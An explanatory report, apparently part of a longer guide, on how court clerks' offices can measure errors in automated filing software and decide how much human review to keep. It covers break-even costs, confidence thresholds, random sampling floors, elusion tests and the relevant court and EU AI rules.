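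If the fault was as uncommon as HMCTS believes, even careful sampling could have missed it for a long time. It would be better to have a program compare the number of documents received in each case with the number a judge can see, and report any difference. This check covers every case and takes almost no staff time. It might also have caught a separate fault in the family courts, in which, sources told the BBC, more than 4,000 documents went missing from hundreds of cases.

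### Complaints, corrections and returns

Some warnings come from outside the sample. In August 2014, four months after the faulty Form E went back online, a man emailed officials about the error. According to The Guardian, officials didn't acknowledge a fault in their reply, and he printed the form and entered the right figures by hand. The form stayed online for another 16 months. Officials could probably have checked his claim in minutes by typing his numbers into the form.

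A complaint about software deserves more attention than one about a clerk's slip, because the same mistake may be in thousands of other files. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many files are affected. By 21 January 2016, after press coverage and an official appeal for people to come forward, only 51 people had emailed HMCTS about their cases, although 3,638 files had a wrong total. An office should therefore test the software after the first credible report rather than wait for a pattern.

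That requires someone to collect the reports. When an MP asked whether the ministry had data on document handling errors or lost filings in the county courts, Sackman (2026) answered in *County Courts* that the information "is not held centrally". Ten courts could each receive one complaint about the same fault and treat it as an isolated error.

A sudden change in corrections or returned filings is a reason to look for a cause, even though neither measures the error rate. When returns by Tarrant County's robots jumped after early November 2023, a monthly count would have shown the change almost at once, and someone could have confirmed whether it was deliberate. The share of filings that the software hands over to staff is worth tracking for the same reason. If that share falls right after an update, the software may have improved, or it may be processing filings that it should hand over.

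These counts cover all filings, so they can reveal changes that a sample of 76 would miss. They are most useful when broken down by filing type. If a type that staff used to correct twice a month suddenly needs either no corrections or ten, the office can read a few of those filings to find out why.

### Notice and testing of software changes

NCSC includes monitoring, maintaining and updating among the stages of an AI system's life, after a court has put the system into use and evaluated it. The vendor usually controls the updates, and an office can't prepare for one it doesn't know about, so the contract has to specify what the vendor must do for the court when the software changes.

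At a minimum, the vendor should give written notice before any change that could affect how the software reads, classifies or dockets filings. This includes changes to an AI model that the vendor buys from another company, which can alter the court's results even if the vendor's own code stays the same. Each filing should carry the version number of the software that handled it. Without that record, an office that finds a fault can't list the filings that went through the faulty version.

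The court should also get time to test the new version before it goes live, and the right to return to the old one. The easiest test is to run last month's filings through both versions in a copy of the system and compare the results. Suppose the two versions agree on 1,490 of the 1,530 filings and differ on 40. A clerk reads those 40 and decides which version was right. If the new version fixed 30 errors and introduced 10, the office knows the net effect on those filings after an hour or two of work. (These numbers are invented.)

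This comparison matters most when updates are frequent. The example office needs four months of error-free samples to rule out a 1% error rate. If the vendor updates the software every month and each update invalidates the earlier evidence, the office will never have enough filings from any one version. By comparing versions, it can keep its earlier results for filings that both versions handle alike and concentrate on the rest. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or show how the new version handles forms that don't appear in past filings.

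Contracts should also require the vendor to tell every customer about a fault that any one of them finds. Counties that use the same product may share some of its rules, so a fault found in one clerk's office could also exist in others.

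## What a missed error costs and where rules require full review

An office that has measured its software and its reviewers, and keeps watching for drift, can estimate how many errors will reach the docket if it cuts review. To decide whether that number is acceptable, it also needs to know what an error costs and who bears the cost, because the fifth premise of the argument for checking less is that the missed errors cost less than the skipped review would have.

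### The break-even calculation

Reviewing a filing pays when

error rate × detection rate × average harm prevented > cost of the review.

The first two numbers multiplied together give the chance that a review finds an error. The third is the harm that finding it avoids.

Based on Texas figures from Tyler Technologies, a review costs about 86 cents, at 2.15 minutes a check and an assumed salary of $50,000 a year. If 1% of filings are faulty and reviewers notice 70% of errors, a review finds an error 0.7% of the time. A review is therefore worth its cost if the average error does more than about $123 of harm ($0.86 ÷ 0.007). If the software improves until only 0.1% of filings are faulty, that threshold rises to about $1,230.

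| Error rate | Break-even harm if reviewers notice every error | If they notice 70% | If they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17 | $25 | $57 |
| 1% | $86 | $123 | $287 |
| 0.1% | $861 | $1,230 | $2,870 |
| 0.01% | $8,610 | $12,300 | $28,700 |

The cost of a review is a rough estimate. Tyler's figure of 2.15 minutes is for an envelope, which can hold more than one filing. In Tarrant County's county courts at law, 63,262 envelopes held 93,593 filings. Dividing the time among the filings gives a cost of about 58 cents each and lowers the $123 threshold to $83. But the $50,000 salary leaves out benefits, supervision and office space. If those add 50%, the threshold for an envelope rises to about $185. These corrections change the threshold by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the range of harm an error can cause, from a few cents to the loss of someone's liberty.

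Review can also prevent much less harm than an error would do if nobody ever found it. If a lawyer would have called within the hour about a wrongly returned filing, catching it in review saves at most an hour. The harm prevented also depends on when the review happens. A clerk who samples filings a week after docketing can still usefully correct a wrong label, but any exposed bank details will already have been public for a week.

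The formula also leaves out the correct filings that reviewers wrongly change. At an error rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 70%, reviewers fix 7 errors in every 10,000 filings. If they wrongly change more than 7 of the 9,990 correct ones, and those mistakes do as much harm as the software's, review makes the docket worse.

When software is wrong often enough, even a crude estimate of harm can show that review is worth its cost. Suppose someone at the Michigan unemployment agency had spent an hour reviewing each fraud finding that MiDAS made alone, at the same pay of about $24 an hour. With 85% of those findings wrong, a reviewer who caught only 30% of the mistakes would have been worth paying if a false accusation cost more than about $94, far less than the $19,910 the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed.

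### What the average hides

Suppose the example office's 1,530 monthly filings consist of 1,500 certificates of service and 30 orders recalling arrest warrants. (A certificate of service is a lawyer's statement that the other side has been sent a document.) The software gets 1% of the certificates wrong, at $5 per error, and 0.1% of the recalls wrong, at $50,000 per error. These figures are invented.

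The office should calculate the break-even point separately for each kind of filing. Reviewing the certificates costs about $1,290 a month and prevents about $50 of harm, so the office should drop that check. Reviewing the recalls costs $26 a month and prevents $1,050, so it should keep that one. A single calculation across all the filings would wrongly favor ending all review, because the average error costs about $105, which is less than the break-even harm of about $125.

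The average also hides how rarely the expensive error happens. With 30 recalls a month and one in 1,000 wrong, a faulty recall occurs about once every three years. A manager looking back over two years of records would have about an even chance of finding that checking recalls had caught nothing.

### Four errors and who pays for them

The following examples are hypothetical, in rough order of seriousness.

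If the software labels a certificate of service as a notice, someone will usually spend a few minutes searching for it. A clerk can fix the label in a minute.

If the software puts a defendant's answer in the wrong case, the plaintiff will see no answer on the docket and may ask for a default judgment, which a court can enter against a party who hasn't responded in time. The defendant may not learn of the judgment until the plaintiff has their bank account frozen. A court can usually set the judgment aside, but the defendant has to ask, may need a lawyer, and probably won't recover all the money and time it takes.

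Suppose the software leaves a sealed record open to the public, and the record contains the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. The court can close the file once it learns of the mistake, but it can't retrieve copies. The person in danger may have no reason to look at the docket, and the former partner won't report the error.

A judge recalls an arrest warrant, and the software dockets the order but leaves the warrant listed as active. Nobody is likely to notice the error, because the person named in the warrant thinks the matter is over. Months later, the police stop that person for a broken tail light and arrest them. They spend a night in jail and may lose their job for missing a shift, and being released doesn't undo either harm.

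The order of the last two is debatable, since an exposed address can get someone killed, while a wrongful arrest may last only an hour. The circumstances of a case can also make an error more serious. For example, a wrong entry on a certificate of service matters much more if a default judgment depends on whether the defendant received the papers.

In all four cases, most of the loss falls on people outside the clerk's office. Moving the misfiled answer to the right case might take a clerk ten minutes, or about $4 of staff time. An office that counted only its own costs would find such errors hardly worth looking for, even if each one costs a defendant thousands of dollars. The harm in the formula has to include everyone's losses, even though the office keeps the savings from cutting review.

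Solving the formula for the error rate shows how rare each type of error must be before review costs more than it saves. The table assumes that a review costs 86 cents and catches 70% of errors, and the harm figures are again invented.

| Error | Assumed harm | Review pays if more than this share of filings is wrong | Filings to check, with no error found, to rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled certificate of service | $5 | 1 in 4 | 16 |
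| Default judgment after a misfiled answer | $2,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 7,000 |
| Exposed sealed record | $20,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 70,000 |
| Unrecorded warrant recall | $50,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 174,000 |

Checking 174,000 filings costs about $150,000, three times the assumed harm from one unrecorded recall. The same ratio holds for any rare error. Review breaks even when error rate × detection rate equals the cost of one review divided by the harm from one error. By the rule of three, an office has to check about 3 ÷ (error rate × detection rate) filings without finding an error to be 95% confident that it is below the break-even point. It therefore has to spend about three times the harm from one error before it can conclude that further review isn't worth the money.

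That is $15 of work for certificates of service, but for warrant recalls, at 30 a month, it would take more than 480 years. The 95% standard is cautious, and an office could reasonably use a lower one for minor errors. For the most serious errors, though, a single court will probably never have enough evidence of its own to justify stopping review because of its cost.

### Whether rights should have a price

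Many people will object to deciding how much to review by comparing costs. A court exists to protect rights, and it seems wrong to let someone go to jail because checking the paperwork would have cost more than the expected harm. The person arrested never agreed to this trade-off and gets none of the savings. The way harm is valued can also be unfair, because if an office values a night in jail by lost wages, a cleaner's liberty counts for less than a surgeon's.

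Full review also harms people, because it delays filings and still misses errors. At a 70% detection rate, reviewers miss three errors in ten, and everyone's filings wait in the queue. Before Tarrant County automated its intake, e-filings there had a 48-hour intake period. One local court in Dallas County had a backlog that reached five months.

Reviewing every warrant recall before docketing can leave people at risk of arrest on a cancelled warrant for longer than no review would. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 recalls a month each wait one day for a clerk to check them before they take effect. In total, people spend 30 days a month at risk of arrest on a warrant that a judge has already cancelled. If the software instead records recalls immediately and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and each error lasts 300 days before anyone finds it, the total averages 9 days a month.

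The office could also let the software record each recall at once and have a clerk check all of them the next day, which brings the total down to about 3 days. The clerk should look for the opposite mistake too, where the software cancels a warrant that is still valid. With sealed records, a clerk should check each document before the public can see it, because a day's delay in publishing usually does little damage and an exposure is permanent.

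The reply shows that checking everything isn't always the safe choice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An office can accept the calculation for fees and labels and still require people to check certain filings regardless of its result, because the office isn't willing to risk anyone's liberty or physical safety to save staff time. That policy is defensible if the office also counts the delay these checks cause and measures how many errors they catch.

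### Official guidance on human oversight

American guidance on AI in courts distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person checks and corrects the output before anyone uses it, which for filings means full review. With a "human on the loop", a person supervises the process and may check only some of the output.

*Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), from the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a group that includes NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute, bases the type of human oversight on risk. Minimal-risk uses need someone on the loop, while moderate-risk and high-risk uses need someone in it. Courts shouldn't let AI make some decisions, such as those about incarceration or family relations. Some information, such as a police informant's identity, itself creates an unacceptable risk.

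Clerks' work includes both minimal-risk and moderate-risk tasks. The Consortium counts retrieving data from routine court filings for internal use as minimal risk, and help with "routine procedural filings" as moderate. Software that reads an answer and writes the docket entry does some of each. The description of moderate-risk errors as "typically discoverable and rectifiable" is more useful to a clerk's office than the labels. A mislabelled certificate can be found and corrected, but an exposed address can't be made private again, and an unrecorded recall is unlikely to be discovered in time.

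The risk levels are judgments, and they can change quickly. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (February 2025) rated drafting an opinion as moderate risk. The August paper raised it to high risk.

The February principles also make court staff fully responsible for reviewing and verifying all AI-generated content. An attached checklist includes a question about whether users personally verify all such content before using it in any court-related work. Taken literally, this rules out filing without human review. But for minimal-risk uses, the same principles require only that someone monitor the processes and outcomes.

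The two statements are compatible if responsibility means answering for every filing, including the ones nobody checked. A chief clerk is already responsible for junior clerks' entries without reading each one. On that reading, the principles don't determine how much an office has to check. Under the principles, courts should still ask who will be harmed if things go wrong "and at what potential cost", which is the same question the break-even calculation addresses with numbers.

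*Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025), a Thomson Reuters Institute article about the August paper, gives a more specific example of a human on the loop, a clerk who monitors "an established robotic process" that extracts data for the case management system and spot-checks it for accuracy. That is close to sampled review of automated filing. Runyon doesn't define "established", and a process can run for years without anyone measuring its error rate. However, the article advises courts to build their own test sets instead of relying on vendors' claims, and to keep testing as the law and the software change.

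Runyon quotes a Korean judge, Bowon Kwon, who suggests asking whether one would delegate the task to another person. Courts have always delegated docketing to clerks, so by this test most filing work could go to software. But a clerk who misunderstands a rule affects only the filings on one desk, while software could repeat the mistake in every filing it handles.

### Whether comfort is evidence

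The National Center for State Courts' interim guidance, *AI and the Courts* (March 2024), gives the most direct official advice on relaxing review. It tells courts to presume that AI output contains errors and to review every document carefully. Once a court is "more comfortable with the technology", it can reconsider, depending on the task, whether periodic spot checks would be enough. The guidance doesn't give an error rate or a sample size for making that decision.

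A reviewer's comfort with the software is a poor reason to reduce review, because careless reviewers become comfortable sooner. Suppose software gets 1% of filings wrong and two clerks each check 300. A clerk who notices 70% of errors has a 12% chance of finding none, while a clerk who notices only 20% has a 55% chance. The less careful clerk is therefore more than four times as likely to find no errors and come away trusting the software. This fits the laboratory finding that people who trusted automation more were worse at monitoring it.

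On a charitable reading, the guidance treats comfort as a reason to reconsider how much to review. It was mainly advice for courts trying out chatbots on simple tasks such as summarising documents. It lists data extraction and entry among the more advanced uses and recommends testing those in pilot projects. An office that followed that advice could collect real accuracy figures, but it would have to decide for itself which figures would justify spot checks.

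### California's rule on generative AI

None of this guidance is binding. California's rule 10.430 is binding, but it may not apply to most filing software. The rule, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required every state court that didn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover use by court staff "for any purpose", and "court staff" includes contractors and volunteers.

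The rule applies only to generative AI, which it defines as a system that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce new content in response to user inputs. Software that picks a filing code from a fixed list or copies a case number from a PDF probably falls outside that definition, but software that composes a docket description of the filing may well be covered. The same product could do both, so an office has to look at what each part does.

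An earlier draft also defined "artificial intelligence" more generally. According to the task force's report, included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), the drafters deleted that definition because the revised rule no longer used the term. As a result, two programs could misfile the same answer with the same consequences, and the rule would apply to only one of them.

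Where the rule does apply, staff must take "reasonable steps" to verify that the material is accurate and to correct errors in any material they use. The task force chose that phrase to make it possible to tell whether staff had complied. The rule doesn't expressly require a person to read every item. A court could argue that a well-designed sample is a reasonable step for routine labels, but that would be much harder to argue for sealed records. The task force also declined to list acceptable uses, because the risk depends heavily on the tool and how a court uses it. Some commenters asked for benchmarking and recordkeeping requirements, but the task force left these out because the invitation to comment hadn't expressly covered them.

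Cutting review could trigger a disclosure requirement under the same rule. Courts must disclose using generative AI when the final version of a written work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". If software composes a docket entry and no clerk edits it, the entry might need a label saying so. The Judicial Council of California doesn't address docket entries specifically, so this is only a possible reading. Courts may also adopt stricter policies than the rule requires, so a California clerk should check the local policy before reducing review.

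### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. The Act doesn't govern an American clerk's office, but a vendor that sells the same product to European courts would have to consider it.

According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the high-risk category for courts covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

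The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies tasks much like a clerk's. It places verifying the payment of court fees and processing electronic signatures outside the high-risk category. Software that sorts incoming claims by type of case might fall within the category, but qualifies for an exemption because the task is narrow or preparatory. Software that extracts the names and roles of parties to help with summonses would also qualify if it fell within the category.

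Sorting software loses its exemption if it also makes recommendations about whether a case is admissible, unless it performs only technical checks. This applies even if court staff later review the recommendations. Returning a filing because it lacks a case number looks like a technical check. Recommending rejection because a claim was filed too late may require a legal judgment about when the time limit began to run, so adding that feature could move a court's filing software into the high-risk category.

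These examples are not definitive. The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that they are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties for high-risk systems in courts haven't started either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the start date as 2 December 2027, after a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this date is fixed, so organisations shouldn't count on another extension.

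Classification under the Act depends on a system's purpose, so it may not reflect the harm an error can do. The European Commission says that software that transcribes hearings isn't high-risk merely because mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. Software that files a warrant recall might likewise count as administrative, although a mistake could put someone in jail.

The Act's preamble also justifies exempting narrow tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, on the ground that AI doesn't increase their limited risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu). That is doubtful for court filings, because one wrong rule in the software can misfile thousands of documents before anyone notices. An exemption frees a court from the Act's high-risk duties, but it isn't evidence that the software makes few mistakes or that its mistakes do little harm.

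## Choosing which filings people review

Once an office has listed the filings that a person must always review, it has to decide how to use its remaining checks. It can draw filings at random, pick those with the lowest confidence scores from the software, or pick those where an error would do the most harm.

Only random selection gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it finds few errors to correct. Suppose 43 of the example office's 1,530 monthly filings are wrong and staff have time to check 295. A random 295 would include about eight of the wrong filings. If staff used a good confidence score to choose the 295, they could find three times as many.

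### Choosing by harm

An office that chooses filings by harm will review a warrant recall before a certificate of service, even when the software is far more likely to have got the recall right. It can also account for the chance of an error by multiplying that chance by the error's cost, as in the break-even calculation. Using the invented harm figures from that calculation, the expected loss is $50 for a recall with a 0.1% chance of error and $1 for a certificate with a 20% chance.

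The multiplication can overstate the value of a check that would prevent only part of the harm. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, tested a similar rule on databases of facts that language models had extracted from documents. Reviewers could check single facts or names that many facts shared. Adding name checks, ranked by the chance of an error times the number of facts affected, left 3 to 4 percentage points more errors than checking facts singly. The rule overvalued name checks because some of the facts contained a second mistake and stayed wrong after the name was fixed. These were simulations on a very different task, but an office that checks filings only after docketing could overvalue its checks in the same way.

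Choosing filings by potential harm also depends on the software's own labels. If the software mistakes a warrant recall for a routine notice, a rule that sends all warrant recalls to a clerk will miss it. A separate search for words like "warrant" or "sealed" anywhere in the document would catch some of these mislabeled filings.

### How a confidence threshold works

Many document-reading programs attach a score between 0 and 1 to each result. The office picks a threshold, and a clerk reviews filings that score below it while the rest go through without review. A filing has several fields, each with its own score, so the cautious choice is to compare the lowest score with the threshold.

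At least one vendor sells courts a similar system. File & ServeXpress' *AI Clerk Review* starts with "Guided Review", in which the software flags possible problems for staff, then moves to "Automated Thresholds", in which it accepts or rejects filings by criteria the court defines. The product page doesn't say whether those criteria include a confidence score and gives no accuracy figures.

Raising the threshold catches more errors but takes more staff time. The table shows this for the example office, using invented scores and assuming that each check takes 2.15 minutes and that reviewers notice every error.

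| Clerk checks filings that score below | Filings checked | Staff hours a month | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 230 | 8 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 520 | 19 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 36 | 40 | 3 |

Each step up costs more per extra error caught. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 16 checks per extra error, or $13 at 86 cents a check. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 takes 60 checks, or $52. The break-even calculation determines where to stop for each kind of filing.

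In practice, though, the office can't see the last column, because nobody has checked those filings.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 filings that score 0.94, about 94 should be correct. The scores in the table pass this test, since the 140 filings that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 contain nine errors, or about 6%.

A useful score is calibrated and also ranks wrong results below right ones. Software that gets 97% of filings right and scores every one of them 0.97 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help reviewers choose which filings to check. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct result scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would have an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that ranked every correct result above every wrong one would have an AUROC of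 1.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor basis for ranking filings for review. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two models on invoices and advertising order forms for OCBC, a Singapore bank. The models' stated confidence and the consistency of their answers over five runs had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. The researchers then built a score from other evidence, such as whether the print was legible, whether the value was in its usual place on similar forms, and whether a second model read the same value. This score had an AUROC above 0.9.

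The better score greatly increased the share of fields the bank could approve automatically. If the bank tolerated errors in at most 10% of the fields it approved automatically, it could approve no more than 7% of all fields using the models' own signals, but 49% to 72% with the combined score and both models. On real invoices, the hardest set, it could approve 28% at a 5% error limit, 49% at 10% and 67% at 20%. Court filings may well be easier, since the models got only 52% to 64% of these fields right before any filtering. But even the strictest limit Jin and colleagues report is looser than most clerks would accept.

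Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, reports a similar gain on invoices, with an AUROC of 0.93 for a combined score and about 0.7 for a model's stated confidence. Kumar, who works for a software vendor, also claims that sending the lowest-scoring 20% of fields to people left the rest 99.1% accurate. That can't be right, because only 73.3% of all the fields were correct. Even a perfect ranking would leave about 7 errors in every 80 remaining fields, or about 92% accuracy. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group with the highest scores. The test set had only 267 fields.

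### Thresholds that stop working

A confidence threshold that works on familiar documents can fail on new ones. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that "thresholds do not transfer", trained a confidence score on invoices and other business documents. On similar documents, fields that scored 0.90 or more were about 95% accurate. On shareholding notices, which the score hadn't been trained on, fields that met the same threshold were only 82% accurate, slightly better than the 77% for all fields on those notices. On filings by foreign agents, fields that met the threshold were 98% accurate, but only 16% of fields met it.

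The researchers found a partial fix that needs little hand-checking. The system also scores whether it has found the right place on the page, and about 120 hand-checked fields from the new form restored most of that score's ranking ability. They don't report the same test for the values themselves. A court that redesigns a form should probably check at least that many fields before relying on the old threshold.

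The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 language models label text and give a confidence score for each label. When the score was at least 0.9, accuracy on the typical task ranged from 62% for one model to 95% for another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), on coding educational material, found that GPT-4o never gave a score above 0.9, so a rule that accepted only scores above 0.9 would have sent everything to people.

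When many results share the same top score, a small change in that score can determine whether all of them are reviewed. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an adjustment lowered one model's highest score on a set of mathematics problems from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With the threshold at 0.90, the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. That failure was obvious, and it was safe because every answer went to review. A vendor's update that raised scores slightly could empty a clerk's review queue just as suddenly, and the staff might mistake this for an improvement.

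### Errors with high scores

Even a good confidence score is high for some wrong results. In one of Jin's cases, a model mistook the sender of an invoice for the customer, with a stated confidence of 95%. In another, it reported the date someone had printed the page as the date of issue, at 94%. The print was perfectly clear, but the model picked the wrong text. Court software could confuse plaintiff and defendant, or a signature date and a filing date, in the same way. Running the model again doesn't reliably help, because it often returns the same wrong answer.

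Such errors can also be common. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a commercial "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability to each. On most tasks, the probabilities were a reasonable guide to accuracy. But when the model rated empathy in online conversations, it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to its answers on 78% of the items, and 62% of those answers were wrong. Rating empathy is very different from docketing, but the researchers could detect the problem only because they had the correct answers to compare with the model's.

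If staff review only the filings below a confidence threshold, nobody checks the software's confident mistakes, just as nobody checks unflagged errors when staff review only exceptions. If the office then retrains the software on staff corrections to those filings, the new version won't learn from its confident mistakes.

### A random floor in every group

The remedy is a random floor, a minimum share of every group of filings, chosen at random, that a person always checks, however high their scores. An office can first select the filings that need review because of the harm an error would do, then those scoring below the threshold, and then a random sample of the rest.

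*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives this arrangement a mathematical basis. In its simplest method, a person checks every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the others with a fixed probability. Each error found counts as one divided by the chance of checking it, so an error found in a 5% spot check counts as 20. The method adjusts the threshold as reviewers find errors, to keep the share of errors that escape review near a chosen target. This works even if the confidence scores don't predict accuracy, although the office then has to check more decisions.

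The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot check, the share of errors that escape review can miss its target by a margin of at least 20 divided by the number of errors so far. For an office with 43 errors a month, that margin would be at least 47 percentage points after one month and about 4 after a year. The proof also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the filings they check.

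*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes audits that use predictions to choose most of the items to check and choose the other 30% at random. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the predictions, the error estimates stayed valid, but the audits needed more checks to reach the same precision.

Now take the example office with its threshold at 0.95. In one month, clerks check all 230 filings below the threshold and find 23 errors. They also check a random 65 of the other 1,300, one in 20, and find one error. (All these numbers are invented.)

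| Group | Filings | Checked | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 230 | 230 | 23 | 1 | 23 |
| Above the threshold | 1,300 | 65 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,530 | 295 | 24 | | 43 |

The estimated error rate is 43 in 1,530, or 2.8%. If the office pooled its checks, it would get 24 errors in 295, or 8.1%. This is almost three times the estimated rate, because the low-scoring filings make up 15% of the docket but 78% of the checks. Dividing the 24 errors by all 1,530 filings would give 1.6%, which is too low because it counts the 1,235 unchecked filings as correct.

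Staff correct the 24 errors they find and leave about 19 on the docket, for an outgoing error rate of about 1.2%.

### How large the floor should be

The estimate of 20 errors above the threshold depends on a single faulty filing. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been zero, and if it had included one more, 40. The 95% interval for one error in 65 runs from 0.04% to 8.3%, so the 1,300 filings could contain anywhere from one error to about 108. The true error rate for the whole docket could then be anything from 1.6% to 8.6%. (The pooled figure of 8.1% happens to fall inside this range, but it would be just as wrong with a larger sample, while the weighted estimate would get closer to the truth.)

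The sample barely shows that the confidence scores work. Clerks found errors in 10% of the filings below the threshold and in one of the 65 above it. If they had found a second error above it, the interval for that group's error rate would have reached 10.7%, and the office couldn't have ruled out that both groups had the same error rate.

A minimum of 65 checks a month is therefore enough to reveal a very high error rate, but too few to estimate the rate precisely. Four months of checks would cover 260 filings. If four of those were wrong, the interval would narrow to between 0.4% and 3.9%. Checking 260 filings in a single month would give the same precision sooner, but would take about seven extra staff hours. An office that is considering a lower threshold, or has just accepted a software update, should probably do the extra checks. When nothing is changing, it can combine the checks from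 several months.

As with any sample, the office should set the floor as a number of filings, not a percentage. A program should draw the sample, and the clerks shouldn't see the scores or know which group a filing came from. Mixing the groups should also make reviewers more likely to notice errors, because about 8% of the filings in the combined queue are wrong, a much higher share than in a purely random sample.

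### The elusion test in litigation

American lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to find the documents they must hand over to the other side. The collection can be far too large to read, so the software sets aside documents it classifies as irrelevant, and the lawyers then need to know which relevant ones it missed.

They use the elusion test, which ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* as a random sample of the documents "not slated for production or human review". The share of relevant documents in the sample is an estimate of the share among all the discarded documents. Litigants sometimes have to run this test. In a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans, summarised by the law firm Sidley, the two sides fought about missing emails, and an agreed order then required one of them to redo part of its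 search and carry out elusion testing.

Checking 65 of the hands-off filings is an elusion test for errors, and it has the same weakness. One wrong filing in 65 is an elusion rate of 1.5%, but the hands-off group is so large that 1.5% of it is about 20 errors. The threshold picked out only 23 of an estimated 43 errors, or 53%, a share lawyers call recall. An office should report both elusion and recall, because the elusion rate can be low even when the scores miss nearly half of the errors.

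ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. A clerk's office could do this by having a second clerk recheck some of the 230 low-scoring filings. If the first reviewers noticed only 70% of the errors in each group, the estimated total would be about 61 errors instead of 43.

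### Social Security's reviews of disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) does selective review on a much larger scale. State agencies decide who qualifies for disability benefits, and federal law requires SSA to review at least half of the approvals before they take effect. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024 covers 354,496 reviewed approvals, 51.3% of the total. Reviewers returned 4.1% to the states for correction, and SSA expected 1.6% to become denials, before any appeals.

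SSA estimates that the reviews, which cost $74 million including appeals, saved $919 million in lifetime benefits. Reviews of disability insurance cases saved about $14 for every dollar spent, compared with $3.30 for cases that involved only Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the program for people with little money. An agency that chose cases by savings alone would move its reviewers to the insurance cases, but the law sets a 50% minimum for each program.

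These results are weak evidence about the 336,677 approvals that SSA didn't review. The report doesn't explain how SSA chose its cases, and it mentions no separate random sample. SSA reviewed a larger share of the approvals that involved both programs (72%) than of those that involved only insurance (44%), and it also returned more of them (4.9% compared with 4.1%). If the unreviewed approvals were as faulty as the reviewed ones, about 5,400 of them should have been refusals, but the number is much lower if SSA is good at picking out likely mistakes. SSA could find out only by reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed cases.

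The report also says that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of insurance decisions, but they returned 4.4% of the insurance approvals as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions SSA expected to stand, so the figure seems to leave out deficiencies that didn't change the outcome.

Because the reviews cover only decisions in the applicant's favor, they can't catch a wrongful refusal. Similarly, a clerk's office that sampled only accepted filings would miss any that were wrongly returned.

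### Minimum samples for small groups

A 5% sampling floor detects errors more reliably in large groups of filings than in small ones. Suppose 40 of the 1,300 hands-off filings each month are in Spanish. A 5% sample would include two of them. If the software gets 10% of these filings wrong, the office has only a 19% chance of seeing an error in a given month.

Confidence scores can hide the difference as well. Suppose the software gives every filing in a batch a score of 0.95 and gets 95% of them right, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. Lawyers submitted three-quarters of the batch, and the software got 98% of those right. People without lawyers submitted the rest, and it got 86% of those right. The software is seven times as likely to get their filings wrong, but they get the same treatment as the lawyers' filings because they have the same score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* found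 in a controlled test that checking the scores alone misses errors that cancel out between groups, while a check that also looks at group membership detects them.

The office therefore needs a minimum number of checks for each group it wants to protect. To rule out a 10% error rate, it has to check 29 filings and find no errors. If it checks 10 of the 40 Spanish filings each month instead of two, it reaches that number in three months, and this adds about 17 minutes of work a month. Because it checks one in four of these filings, it has to count each error it finds in them as four, while an error elsewhere above the threshold still counts as about 20. If a group has only a handful of filings a month, it's simpler to check them all.

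An office shouldn't assume it knows which groups the software serves badly. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that their decision model's confidence would be less reliable on Indian English than on their other short texts, but the model was better calibrated on that task than any other model they tested. They point out that one test on one dialect can't show that a model is fair, and the result could easily differ for handwritten forms or filings in Vietnamese.

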